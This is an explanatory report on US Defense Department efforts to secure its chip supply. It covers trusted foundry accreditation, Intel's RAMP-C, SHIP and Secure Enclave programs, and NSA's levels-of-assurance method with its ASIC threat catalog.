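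The third program, AISS (Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon), started a few years later. It aimed to develop design software that automatically adds protective circuits to a chip after the designer has chosen how to balance security against speed, size and power use. These circuits can make a chip harder to copy or reverse-engineer and can help detect tampering. But they take up space, and designers still have to trust the software that inserts them.

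Officials described the aims of this research to Congress in 2015 but gave no detection rates or costs. The 2019 target passed, and none of the three programs has replaced accreditation. In 2023 Coleman's panel of 27 experts concluded that the department needed extra measures to make commercially made parts suitable for its systems, and that those requirements could not yet be met. By then the department was focusing more on checking data recorded during design and manufacturing.

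### The gap between accredited and commercial chips

While the research went on, accredited technology fell further behind. Merritt reported that in 2017 the Trusted Foundry could make nothing finer than 32 nm. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, the Defense Department's only leading-edge trusted supplier, gave up developing its 7 nm process and cut 455 jobs in New York. The Potomac Institute cited the decision as evidence that fewer companies were pursuing the most advanced technology.

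DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process on March 31, 2023. The company runs the process in Malta, New York, at a plant it built rather than acquired from IBM. Coleman found no plan of record at that time to accredit anything newer. In early 2026, the most advanced process that GlobalFoundries advertised to defense customers in its *From Fab to the Field* was still from the same family.

| Year | Newest accredited process at GlobalFoundries | Newest process in volume production anywhere | Generations behind |
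|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32 nm | 10 nm | 3 |
| 2023 | 12 nm | 3 nm | 4 |
| 2026 | 12 nm | 2 nm | 5 |

Node names are nominal, and the last column counts the main steps between them, treating 12 nm as a refinement of the 14 nm generation. The 2023 accreditation was a large improvement for defense programs but did not close the gap, because TSMC and Samsung had advanced further in the same six years. Accreditation itself caused part of the delay, as GlobalFoundries had been selling 12 nm chips to commercial customers since 2018.

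The gap matters most for systems that must process a lot of data with little power. In written answers to Congress, the department named radar, electronic warfare, drones and equipment that soldiers carry. Other chips gain less from a smaller node, which can make analog circuits perform worse. A program that needs a newer process can buy a commercial FPGA, ask for an exception, or use one of the department's separate arrangements with Intel.

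### The factories since 2022

The two plants that IBM gave up now have different owners. GlobalFoundries kept Burlington, which is still accredited and makes chips for radio and radar. In 2019 it agreed to sell East Fishkill to onsemi, an American maker of power and sensor chips, which had taken over the plant by early 2023. DMEA accredited it under onsemi in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). East Fishkill has the same Category 1A status as Malta but specializes in power devices and image sensors, so a program that once ordered IBM's digital chips there could not simply reorder them.

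The Defense Department paid to keep some of the older technology in production. In 2022 it signed a $117 million agreement with GlobalFoundries for chips made in Malta, New York, on a 45 nm silicon-on-insulator process, Semiconductor Digest reported. Silicon-on-insulator chips have a thin insulating layer beneath the transistors. IBM had specialized in this technology, and the Potomac Institute had urged the department to find a second source for one version of it.

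In September 2023 the Trusted Access Program Office awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract, the third in the series that began with IBM. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* (2023) gives a spending ceiling of $3.1 billion and an initial award of $17.3 million, about half a percent of the ceiling. The government may order less than the ceiling allows. Spending the full amount would average $310 million a year, almost five times what the government spent on Trusted services in 2015.

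Another accredited foundry changed hands in 2026. IonQ, an American quantum-computing company, agreed in January to buy SkyWater Technology, which makes chips in Minnesota. SkyWater also makes specialized chips for IonQ's rivals, and the government had taken stakes in some of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, privately pressed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make IonQ guarantee those rivals continued access, according to Semafor's *Pentagon loses pressure campaign to restrict quantum merger*.

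The FTC's chairman agreed with Michael. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026), he argued that IonQ could delay or refuse its rivals' orders and see their confidential designs, and that a forced move to another foundry could set their projects back by many months. FTC staff negotiated terms under which SkyWater would have stayed open to competitors, kept their technical information separate and accepted an outside monitor. The only other commissioner refused to support those terms. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2026), he wrote that SkyWater was not a "must have" supplier, that it had reported only eight customers of this kind, and that any harm would be short-lived because federal money was helping to build other quantum foundries.

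With the vote split, the sale closed on July 31 without conditions. The department had less leverage than in 2015 because the foreign-investment review does not cover purchases by American companies, and the FTC's job is to protect competition, not military supply. The dispute also concerned quantum chips more than weapons. IonQ has said it wants a trusted foundry partly to work on defense programs, which gives it a reason to keep SkyWater's accreditation. On the day of the sale, SkyWater still described itself as a Category 1A Trusted Foundry.

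## Getting access to leading-edge US fabs and packaging

A defense designer who needs a process newer than GlobalFoundries' accredited 12 nm must use a commercial fab. Since 2020 the Department of Defense has funded several ways to do this in the United States. The first two, RAMP-C and SHIP, were research programs. The Pentagon's research and engineering office ran both under its Trusted and Assured Microelectronics (T&AM) program, though writers often credit them to DARPA.

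Under RAMP-C (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial), contractors tried out designs on Intel's newest manufacturing process. SHIP (State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging) did the same for packaging. Two later efforts, Secure Enclave and Rapid Assured Access, also cover production.

All four depend on companies that mainly serve other customers. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that even an order raised from 10,000 to 100,000 units is still too small for modern chip development.

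### RAMP-C and Intel's 18A process

Intel was a natural partner because it is the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips. However, it had launched its foundry business only in 2021, the year it won the first phase of RAMP-C. When a company makes its own chips, its designers can solve problems by talking directly to its process engineers, but outside customers need a reliable process design kit and licensed circuit blocks that work on the process. Intel (2021) planned to develop these with IBM and the design-software companies Cadence and Synopsys, and to make test chips on a process called 18A.

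The name 18A stands for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm, though like other node names it doesn't refer to an actual dimension of the transistor. In an 18A transistor, the gate that switches the current wraps all the way around the channel, which reduces leakage when the transistor is off. Intel also moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wiring on the front.

According to Gleason, in *Intel Secure Enclave*, Intel's 18A process can deliver five times the power efficiency of Intel 16, or twice the performance, in as little as a tenth of the area. At that efficiency, a radar processor that draws 50 watts on Intel 16 could do the same work on 10. Gleason runs Intel's government business, though, and the comparison is with an older Intel process. A program moving from GlobalFoundries' 12 nm might gain less.

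The research office managed RAMP-C through the Navy's center at Crane, Indiana, and paid for it under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible kind of contract that the department often uses for prototypes. The work had three phases, which Intel (2024) described when it won the last one:

- **Phase one, from 2021.** Intel drew up plans for the technology and its yield (the share of dies that work), developed circuit blocks and design tools, and prepared customers to submit test chips.
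- **Phase two.** Intel brought in Boeing and Northrop Grumman to design chips for 18A and tape them out, which means sending the finished layout to the foundry. It also kept adding circuit blocks and tools.
- **Phase three, from April 2024.** Customers taped out and tested early prototypes of actual products, both commercial and military. Intel later added two smaller defense companies, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems.

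The commercial customers included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. Stu Pann, who then ran Intel's foundry business, said in 2024 that RAMP-C was paying for test chips from IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. He said the money let them use unfinished design kits, "which normally they wouldn't do". The transistor models and layout rules in an unfinished kit can still change, so a customer may have to redo months of work. In return, Intel learned how these companies rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

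GlobalFoundries had sold its 12 nm process commercially for about five years before DMEA accredited it. By contrast, an Intel vice president said that 18A would give government and defense customers a leading-edge process at the same time as commercial customers, for the first time in decades.

### What RAMP-C had delivered by July 2026

Intel announced the program's completion on July 28, 2026. (The announcement gives the launch date as both September and October 2021.) By then, according to Intel (2026), the program had produced a working process, design tools, licensed blocks and "validated prototypes". Intel did not say how many prototypes it meant, who designed them or how they performed. In 2024, the department's principal director for microelectronics said RAMP-C would demonstrate prototype production in 2025.

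RAMP-C reached the prototype stage for defense chips, but a defense program needs more than a prototype before it can put a chip in a weapon. A test chip carries sample circuits that show whether the process behaves as the design kit predicts, and may have no use outside a laboratory. A product prototype is an early version of the real chip, made in small numbers so engineers can find its faults. Production means making a qualified design to order, at a known price and yield, for as long as the program needs it.

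Intel was meanwhile increasing its own 18A output toward high volume, but the announcement did not name a production customer from RAMP-C. Tom's Hardware suggests that secrecy around defense products may explain this, but there is also little evidence of commercial demand for Intel's foundry. Fortinet, the first outside foundry customer Intel has named under its current chief executive, chose the older Intel 4 process. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel's stock in 2025 without committing to have Intel make any of its chips.

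In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $293 million, or about 5 percent, of the foundry business's $5.8 billion revenue, and the business made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. RAMP-C was meant to give the department access to a foundry that commercial orders would sustain. If those orders don't come, the department could again depend on a loss-making supplier, as it did with IBM.

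RAMP-C also made different security assumptions from the Trusted Foundry program. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes its goal as showing that the department could use advanced technology securely without depending on a closed, secure fab. This approach gives up the main protection that accreditation offers, control over the people who handle the chip, so another protection has to replace it. Intel's accounts of the three phases cover tools, customers and prototypes but do not explain how a customer would check that a finished chip was unaltered. The research office explored part of that problem in RAMP, a similarly named pilot on secure design and data.

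### SHIP and packages with several dies

A leading-edge die needs a package, and the package increasingly determines what the chip can do. A conventional package holds one die and connects it to a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several dies in one package, side by side or stacked, with much shorter and denser connections than those on a board. One of Intel's methods, EMIB, embeds a small silicon bridge in the package beneath the edges of two neighboring dies, and fine wires in the bridge carry signals between them.

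Combining dies helps a customer with small orders because the custom part of the system can be small. A radar maker could combine a commercial FPGA die with a custom die for the secret function and a third die that digitizes the antenna signals. The digital parts could use the newest process, and the analog part could use an older one that suits it better. Gleason recommends this mix and says the dies can come from Intel or other companies.

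SHIP had a digital track, led by Intel, and a radio-frequency track, led by Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips. Intel won the second phase of the digital track in 2020. A digital package joins processors, FPGAs and memory, and has to move large amounts of data between them. A radio-frequency package joins amplifiers, filters and control chips, often made from different materials, and has to carry away heat and keep signals from interfering with each other.

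Intel had delivered its first multi-chip prototypes by 2023, according to a republished Tom's Hardware article, *Intel confirms 3 billion award for Secure Enclave*. As with RAMP-C, these were prototypes, not a production line for weapons. In 2024, the National Academies recommended that the department keep funding SHIP and its successor, SHIP 2.0, and work with commercial manufacturers on customized processes where it needs them.

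In its 2021 announcement, Intel described the programs as a sequence in which contractors would design chips under RAMP, have them made under RAMP-C, and package and test them under SHIP. Intel also said that SHIP would develop "measurably secure" packaging, but did not specify what would be measured. Security is harder to measure for a package of several dies than for a single chip, because each die has its own designers, masks and fab. A buyer with good evidence that the custom die is secure may know almost nothing about the memory beside it. Whoever assembles the package also learns how the parts connect, which can reveal much about what the system does.

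### SkyWater's packaging plant in Florida

SkyWater's plant in Osceola County, Florida, is another domestic option for packaging. The Department of Defense awarded the county and the company a five-year contract worth up to $190 million to equip the site for fan-out wafer-level packaging. In this method, the manufacturer sets dies apart in a sheet of molding compound and adds wiring that extends beyond the edges of each die, which leaves room for more connections.

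DMEA has accredited the Florida site as a Category 1A trusted supplier, but Defense and Munitions reported that the packaging program did not require this. The department was therefore willing to fund a domestic packaging plant without requiring accreditation. SkyWater applied anyway, which helps contractors looking for an accredited packager.

The plant does not give designers access to a newer process, because SkyWater Technology specializes in older generations, which it calls foundational nodes. A designer could have dies made elsewhere and send them to Florida, but if they came from an unaccredited fab, the accredited packager could vouch only for what happened after they arrived. SkyWater continues to sell packaging services under IonQ's ownership.

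### Secure Enclave

The largest of these efforts is Secure Enclave, which the Defense Department manages with the Commerce Department. The government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it in September 2024. Congress required the money to come from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. As a result, Intel's separate commercial grant shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion. Intel and the government finalized both awards that November.

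According to Albon, Secure Enclave is meant to create an end-to-end capability for producing advanced chips that meets specifically military requirements, with the funding going into improvements at commercial factories. Hawkins and King (2024), in *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military*, called the program "secretive", and few details are public. The award is close in size to the $3.1 billion ceiling on GlobalFoundries' latest Trusted contract, but that contract pays for chips and services as programs order them, while Secure Enclave pays to set up the ability to make chips.

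Gleason calls Secure Enclave a "protected overlay" on Intel's commercial manufacturing, covering design, fabrication and packaging. An overlay is a set of extra steps that a company adds to its normal process to meet a government requirement. Military wafers can go through the same machines as commercial ones, which saves the cost of a separate fab. Intel has not published the extra steps it uses, but they might include restricting who can open the design files, using cleared staff for some tasks, and keeping separate custody records for the wafers.

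An outside company can also provide some of this protection. DMEA reports on the website it shares with the Trusted Access Program Office that it has accredited IBM to provide security services inside an unnamed American maker of advanced chips. The accreditation covers IBM's services and does not by itself mean the chipmaker is a trusted supplier.

The financing changed in August 2025, when the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel's common stock. Intel said that $5.7 billion would come from CHIPS Act grants it had not yet received and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave award, which the 2024 announcements had rounded to $3 billion. The government therefore received shares for money it had already promised. Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations.

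Intel (2025) reported receiving $5.7 billion in the third quarter of that year. The remaining $3.2 billion equals the Secure Enclave portion, which suggests that the government was withholding it until Intel did the work. The stake gives the government a financial interest in keeping Intel's fabs open, which may improve availability, but it does not help a weapons program determine whether a particular wafer is sound.

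Secure Enclave's progress is hard to judge from outside. When Intel closed RAMP-C in July 2026, it said that the program's customers could use Secure Enclave for secure, high-volume manufacturing, but it did not name a chip that Secure Enclave had produced or report any volumes. Some customers would not want their chips named. Gleason also points out that designing custom silicon can take years and that cost and schedule often outweigh performance for defense programs. A contractor that tested its first prototype in 2025 or 2026 could easily be some way from ordering production wafers.

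### Rapid Assured Access

The Trusted Access Program Office would run Rapid Assured Access, a contracting program for buying from several foundries. DMEA issued the solicitation in late June 2026. Government programs and contractors would order on terms and prices the office had already negotiated, as they do under its existing contract with GlobalFoundries.

*DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* (Jamison, 2026) gives the main conditions for bidders. A bidder must operate a production-qualified foundry in the continental United States and offer several process nodes. It must also supply design kits, basic circuit blocks and supporting services such as packaging, testing and shared wafer runs. Each winner would get its own contract, and new suppliers could join later. All would share a ceiling of $500 million, about a sixth of the ceiling on GlobalFoundries'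 contract.

The program covers prototypes and production but does not guarantee access to leading-edge processes. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026), a March notice asking companies about their capabilities, listed processes from 7 nm to 1 micron as examples. The processes a designer can order will depend on which foundries bid. Jamison's list does not restrict foundry ownership, so a foreign-owned US plant, such as TSMC's in Arizona, might qualify.

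DMEA apparently does not require bidders to be accredited. The March notice asked whether companies could offer a Trusted flow for work up to Secret, or one that complied with arms-export rules, but described both as "not required". The conditions Jamison lists from the final solicitation do not include accreditation either, although his article refers to "trusted" foundry services. Such a contract does not waive Instruction 5200.44, so a program that wanted a custom missile chip from an unaccredited foundry would still need an exception.

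The March notice asked whether foundries could give 12 months' warning before ending a process, because ordinary commercial notices were "not sufficient". In 2004, IBM had agreed to give two years' warning. A year may be enough to place a last order, but probably not to move a chip to another process.

Offers for the Defense Microelectronics Activity's solicitation, also titled *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026), were first due on July 27. The last of its five amendments moved the deadline to August 6. As far as is publicly known, the department has not announced any awards.

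### Domestic production and assured production

Officials and companies often use "domestic", "secure" and "trusted" almost interchangeably when they describe these programs. Intel, for instance, describes its growing 18A production as a "trusted source" of advanced chips. A US location does help with assurance. A US fab is not exposed to a blockade of Taiwan or an earthquake there. Government inspectors can visit it easily, its staff can apply for clearances, and American courts can punish an employee who steals a design.

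These advantages do not cover every step in making a chip, however. Suppose an Arizona fab makes a missile chip for a contractor. The designers may have licensed circuit blocks from a company abroad, and the fab may buy its masks abroad too. In its March notice, DMEA asked foundries which country their masks came from and whether they could get domestic ones instead, so officials evidently did not assume that American fabs use American masks. A foreign mask shop could copy or alter the design before the Arizona fab exposed any wafers. The finished wafers might then go to Asia for packaging.

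Even the steps done in Arizona are only as secure as the plant's controls. An ordinary commercial fab has no reason to clear its technicians or account for every die as a Trusted flow requires. A dishonest employee can work at a fab in any country, and an intruder can reach its network from abroad. If the chip fails years later, knowing that it was made in the US won't help investigators find out whether someone changed the layout.

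A domestic supplier can also leave for commercial reasons, as IBM did. Assurance does not always require a US location, since DMEA has accredited sites in Quebec and Sydney. A Trusted flow in Sydney could protect a given chip against tampering better than a standard commercial flow in Arizona, though the Arizona fab might offer a far better process.

The table compares the routes with GlobalFoundries' Trusted flow. "Capacity" means the ability to order production chips or packaging, and "secrecy" means protection for the design. "Evidence of integrity" means information that could help show nobody altered the product.

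| Route | Technology | Stage in late 2026 | Capacity | Secrecy | Evidence of integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries Trusted flow | 12 nm and older | In production | Yes | Yes, for work up to Secret | Custody records, but no check of the circuit |
| RAMP-C | Intel 18A | Completed with tested prototypes | No, prototypes only | A program goal, but Intel has published no details | None published |
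| SHIP | Packages with several dies, digital and radio-frequency | Intel delivered digital prototypes by 2023 | No, prototypes only | Intel has published no details | A stated goal, but no published measurements |
| SkyWater Florida | Fan-out packaging | Accredited; up to $190 million to equip the site | Yes, as the line comes into service | Yes, through accredited handling | Custody records for the packaging step only |
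| Secure Enclave | Intel 18A and advanced packaging | Funded; no production chips named | Intended | Yes, by design, though the controls are not public | None published |
| Rapid Assured Access | Depends on the winning foundries | Offers closed in August; no known awards | Intended, for prototypes and production | Depends on the flow each foundry offers | Depends on the foundry and the order |

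## Setting the level of assurance a chip needs

Extra protection costs money and takes time, so a program has to decide how much each chip needs. An earlier version of Instruction 5200.44 based this decision on how critical the system is and what the component does in it, according to slides hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association. In July 2022, NSA turned that principle into a procedure in a report for the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC). The procedure assigns each chip one of three levels of assurance (LoA1, LoA2 or LoA3). Johnson (2023), in *Field Programmable Gate Array Levels of Assurance and Best Practices Overview*, traces the work to the 2019 defense authorization act, in which Congress ordered standards for hardware assurance.

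The levels apply to both FPGAs and ASICs and concern integrity, meaning confidence that no adversary has made the chip misbehave. Programs protect the secrecy of a design under separate rules, and a chip with a highly classified design could still get a low level if the system would work well enough without the chip. The level does not replace the rule on accredited suppliers. According to the chip-technology company Rambus, NSA's August 2026 guidance for ASICs still requires those suppliers unless the program requests a waiver.

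### Grading the whole system

The program starts with the harm to the country if the system failed or an adversary took control of it. NSA gives these typical criteria:

| Level | Harm | Effect on essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | A meaningful loss of government capability; harm to US personnel, property or interests | They remain available |
| LoA2 | Grave consequences; serious harm | They may be degraded, but backups can take over, and the failure does not spread across many defense or allied systems |
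| LoA3 | Extremely grave consequences; exceptionally grave harm | They stop working; the failure may spread across many defense systems and may threaten the government's existence |

The milestone decision authority, the official who approves a program's move from one development phase to the next, makes the final decision. For a bomber that carries nuclear weapons, this official could reasonably choose LoA3, the level NSA gives the airplane in its example. The procedure does not cover systems below LoA1, but their programs can still use LoA1 protections.

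Some systems fit none of the descriptions. For example, a supply network's failure might spread to many other systems without threatening the government's existence. The LoA3 conditions do not quite cover this network because NSA joins them with "and", and LoA2 does not fit because it rules out a failure that spreads. The official has to decide which description is closer.

### Rating each component

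The program first gives every critical component the same assurance level as the system. Engineers then look for components whose level they can safely lower, using the analysis that identified the critical components. DoD's *Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN) Analysis* (2014) defines four ratings for how a component's failure would affect the mission: total mission failure (I), significant or unacceptable degradation (II), partial or acceptable degradation (III), and negligible effect (IV). The most serious rating has the lowest number, the reverse of the levels of assurance.

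The Defense Acquisition University training page *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment* rates three chips in a combat aircraft. An ASIC in the targeting computer gets the most serious rating because the aircraft cannot aim at ground targets without it. The radar's processor comes next because without it the pilot would have to find enemy aircraft by eye. An FPGA in the GPS computer gets a rating of only partial degradation because the aircraft could still use weapons that do not need GPS.

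Suppose the bomber has the same targeting ASIC and GPS FPGA, plus a small FPGA that distributes power among the onboard computers. The power controller has simple logic and handles no secrets, so an engineer might at first rate its effect as negligible.

The program then combines each component's rating with the system's level. Johnson gives the full mapping:

| System level | Negligible | Partial or acceptable | Significant or unacceptable | Total mission failure |
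|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | Not applicable | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

In the LoA3 bomber, the targeting ASIC stays at LoA3, the GPS FPGA drops to LoA2, and the power controller to LoA1. DAU recommends no countermeasures for its GPS chip because of the lower rating, but under NSA's mapping even a chip of negligible importance needs LoA1 protection in an LoA3 system.

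The two most serious ratings always lead to the same level of assurance, so engineers do not need to decide whether a failure would end the mission or only badly damage it. Whether the damage is "acceptable" matters much more, because it determines whether a chip in an LoA2 or LoA3 system drops a level.

### Why the power controller stays at LoA3

The levels from the table are provisional, because an adversary may be able to use a chip with a minor job to reach one with a major job. NSA says that a networked component's level should be at least as high as that of any component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. A trusted relationship exists when one device sends input to another that can act on it. Two devices on a shared bus (a set of wires that carries data among several chips) are also a risk, even if they don't normally communicate.

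In NSA's warning example, an adversary who controlled the bomber's power controller could switch off the targeting computer just before the crew released a weapon, without touching the targeting ASIC. DoD reaches the same result by giving anything a critical function depends on the same rating as the function itself. The power controller's rating therefore rises from negligible to total mission failure, and its level of assurance goes from LoA1 back to LoA3.

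The GPS FPGA might also need a higher level of assurance. If the targeting computer acts on the FPGA's position data, the two have a trusted relationship and the FPGA needs LoA3. In addition, DAU's rating considers only what happens if GPS guidance stops working. An altered chip might instead send a weapon to the wrong coordinates, which could be much worse than having no GPS.

Designers can sometimes justify a lower level by changing the system. They could keep the GPS FPGA off the targeting computer's bus, or put a filter between the FPGA and the computer to block unexpected messages. But DoD counts a component that protects a critical function as critical too, so the filter would need LoA3. Adding the filter may still be worthwhile if it is much simpler than the FPGA and easier to check.

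The rule is awkward to apply to NSA's own example of an airplane. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's security blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the encrypted radio has LoA3, the flight controls LoA2 and the ground-speed sensor LoA1. By NSA's mapping, LoA2 in an LoA3 airplane means that losing the flight controls would do only partial, acceptable damage to the mission, which is hard to believe unless there is a backup. The sensor probably also sends its readings to a computer with a higher level, so it would need a filter to stay at LoA1. NSA may only have wanted to show one component at each level.

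### The attacks that each level covers

The component's level determines which attacks the program must counter. NSA sorts attacks by five criteria. Three of them describe the cost to the adversary:

- **Access** is how many people, networks or sites the adversary must get into, and how hard that is.
- **Technology** is how advanced the adversary's tools and techniques must be.
- **Investment** is the labor, money and time the attack takes.

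The other two describe how useful the attack would be:

- **Value of effect** is how much damage a successful attack does.
- **Targetability** is how well the adversary can choose the target, the time and the result.

Each level adds attacks to those covered by the levels below it:

| Criterion | LoA1 | LoA2 adds | LoA3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point of access | One difficult point, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
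| Technology | Public tools and research, or simple advances on them | Tools that are not public but could be built with little risk of failure | Tools that research suggests are feasible |
| Investment | Up to about six person-years of specialist work | Up to 50 person-years across many fields | A nation-scale effort across many organizations |
| Value of effect | Disables or takes over a system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance in a general way |
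| Targetability | The adversary can aim and time it | It works only on some systems, which the adversary cannot choose | It is blind: hard to aim, predict or time |

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, six person-years cost $1.8 million and 50 cost $15 million. Both are small sums for a national intelligence service.

An attack belongs at LoA1 only if it stays within all five LoA1 limits. Suppose an engineer without a security clearance uses ordinary design software to hide a circuit in the targeting ASIC that shuts the chip down when it receives a radio signal. If the preparation takes two specialists two years, this is an LoA1 attack. If the only person who can make the change has a clearance, the attack belongs at LoA2, because NSA treats a single cleared American as a difficult point of access. If the adversary also needs a cleared technician at the foundry, the attack belongs at LoA3.

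NSA starts with attacks that require few resources and are useful to an adversary, because these are the most likely. Even an LoA1 program has to counter an attack that needs few people and works on command, because it threatens almost any weapon. Adversaries have less reason to spend years recruiting several cleared insiders, or to make a change whose effects they cannot control, so guarding against these attacks makes sense only when a successful one would be disastrous.

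Some attacks therefore appear only at LoA3 even if they take little effort. For example, someone at a foundry might shift a process setting so that chips wear out early. But the adversary could not choose when the chips failed, and failures that came too soon might reveal the attack. At LoA1 or LoA2, a program would have to rely on its ordinary reliability tests to notice the problem.

At LoA3, NSA expects a program to analyze the threats to its particular system, perhaps with a JFAC laboratory, but the program does not have to counter every conceivable attack. It can dismiss an attack that is blind, extremely expensive and of little value, but not one that is merely blind. NSA admits in its 2023 guide to LoA3 FPGAs that a program cannot always remove a threat completely, even with the recommended protections.

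### Who counts as easy access

NSA defines easy access broadly. It includes any individual American without a clearance, a US company's office abroad, any foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain, and any network connected to the internet, whatever its other security measures. NSA makes no exception for companies from allied countries or for foreign-owned plants in the United States, so TSMC's factory in Arizona would count.

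The program can still use such a company, but it must assume that an adversary could easily work through it, and must counter the resulting attacks even at LoA1. For example, if a foreign-owned firm packages the bomber's GPS FPGAs, the program cannot dismiss a swap at the packaging plant as too difficult.

Clearances make access harder but are a poor measure of who might sabotage a chip. NSA says the government has no specific way to assess people for that risk. It accepts redundancy as an equally valid protection, so two engineers who check each other's work might serve as well as one with a clearance.

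At LoA3, NSA assumes that at least one cleared insider is working for the adversary. The Trusted Foundry program relies largely on cleared staff and classified buildings, but under this assumption they cannot be the only protection. Many LoA3 measures therefore use two teams or an independent team.

### Judgments and falling attack costs

Johnson describes LoA1 as an acceptable level of confidence, LoA2 as medium and LoA3 as high, without giving probabilities. An LoA2 chip should be safer than the same chip at LoA1, but nobody can say by how much. The ratings that produce the levels also depend on experts' opinions about what would count as unacceptable damage.

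The department's older method can easily turn such judgments into misleading numbers. DoD offers programs a questionnaire with 13 questions about the supply chain and suggests converting the share of "no" answers into a likelihood of attack. If all 13 questions apply, three "no" answers (23 percent) give a low likelihood, but a fourth (31 percent) raises it one grade. A question about who prints the technical manuals counts as much as one about using accredited suppliers for ASICs.

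NSA's criteria are better because they concern what an adversary would need. They still rest on estimates, and NSA does not explain how to calculate the person-years for an attack that nobody has carried out. One expert might estimate five and another eight, which would put the same attack at different levels. Most programs can avoid this problem by using NSA's catalogs, in which NSA has already sorted the main threats. According to Johnson, JFAC decided that experts knew enough to write the first guides without waiting for more research.

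Estimates of the resources an attack requires can also go out of date. A technique that took a large team may need only a few specialists after someone publishes a tool for it, so an LoA2 attack can become an LoA1 attack. Designers sometimes scramble a design to make it harder to understand, but NSA does not count this as increasing the resources an adversary needs at LoA1. When designers relied on scrambling in the past, new techniques for undoing it soon appeared.

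NSA allows for some of this progress in advance. At LoA1, NSA assumes the adversary can use published academic research, the results of unclassified government research, and straightforward improvements to public tools. It also tells LoA1 programs to keep up with new technology and standards.

NSA recommends that each program decide which events will trigger a review of its protections, including a change of supplier, a new version of the design software, a newly discovered weakness in the chip and a change in the threat. If none of these happens, the chip keeps its level. This works only if someone notices the change, and a cheaper method of attack may stay secret for years. A fixed review date would help, and DoD tells programs to repeat their analysis before each major technical review. But most of those reviews happen during development, and a bomber may fly for decades afterward.

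A late review may also find a problem that the program can no longer afford to fix. The program could update an FPGA's configuration file, but it cannot add protections to the manufacture of an ASIC that is already flying. DoD advises programs with no information about a threat to assume that it is medium or high, because adding protection later could be prohibitively expensive.

The bomber's targeting ASIC needs LoA3, but the program has no published guide to follow. In November 2026, NSA's list of these reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, included FPGA guides for all three levels but an ASIC guide only for LoA1. The program would have to work out the remaining protections with JFAC. NSA recommends that LoA2 and LoA3 programs consult JFAC before each milestone and major design review, while engineers can still change the chip.

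## Countering the threats at the chosen level

A program whose ASIC needs only LoA1 can use two reports that NSA and the JFAC laboratories released on August 25, 2026. The *ASIC Best Practices Threat Catalog* describes how an adversary might compromise a custom chip. The *Application Specific Integrated Circuit Level of Assurance 1 Best Practices* recommends protections against the attacks that matter at LoA1. According to Intelligence Community News, NSA based the LoA1 report on public use cases and on advice from specialists in chip design, hardware security, wafer manufacturing and supply chains.

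Both reports deal with deliberate attacks, not ordinary design mistakes. Rambus notes that the LoA1 report mainly covers single-die packages. Multi-die packages, like those Intel built under SHIP, are outside its main scope, though some of the advice may still apply. The report also leaves out the firmware and software that run on the chip, and it generally treats secrecy as a separate subject unless it overlaps with integrity.

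PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* describes a threat that seems to fall in this overlap. The catalog covers attempts to remove a chip's defenses against side-channel analysis, which works out secret keys from physical signals such as the chip's power use. Someone who removes these defenses during layout alters the chip and exposes its keys.

### The threat catalog

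NSA sorts the threats into 18 categories by what they have in common and which protections work against them. Rambus lists 17 points of compromise from the LoA1 report, and the table groups them by stage. The names in the table may not match NSA's category headings exactly.

| Stage | Point of compromise | What an adversary might do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Design requirements | Weaken the description of what the chip must do |
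| Design | IT systems | Break into the computers that hold the design |
| Design | Design software | Make the software add or remove circuits |
| Design | Third-party IP | Hide a function in a licensed circuit block |
| Design | Hardware code | Change the engineers' own description of the logic |
| Design | Design scripts | Change the commands that run the design software, for example to skip a check |
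| Design | Netlists | Edit the list of logic gates and their connections |
| Design | Foundry process information | Supply false layout rules or transistor models |
| Design | Physical design | Change where the transistors and wires go |
| Handover | Tapeout | Replace or edit the layout file on its way to manufacturing |
| Manufacturing | Wafer manufacturing | Build something other than the submitted design |
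| Finishing | Test | Pass bad chips or hide a suspicious result |
| Finishing | Personalization | Store the wrong keys, settings or serial numbers in the chips |
| Finishing | Dicing | Steal or swap dies as the wafer is cut up |
| Finishing | Packaging | Put a different die in the package |
| Delivery | Delivery | Swap the finished chips in transit |
| Delivery | User documentation | Mislead customers into using the chip unsafely |

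Nine of the 17 come before the layout file leaves the designers. When the Trusted Foundry program began in 2004, it protected only the foundry's steps, so it would have missed all nine. Much of the work now falls to the design contractor, although the count does not measure how likely each attack is.

### How a program chooses its protections

The program office and its contractors have to work out which threats apply to their chip. For each of those threats, NSA's LoA1 report gives them several measures to choose from. They can write their choices into the program protection plan, which sets out how the program will protect its critical components.

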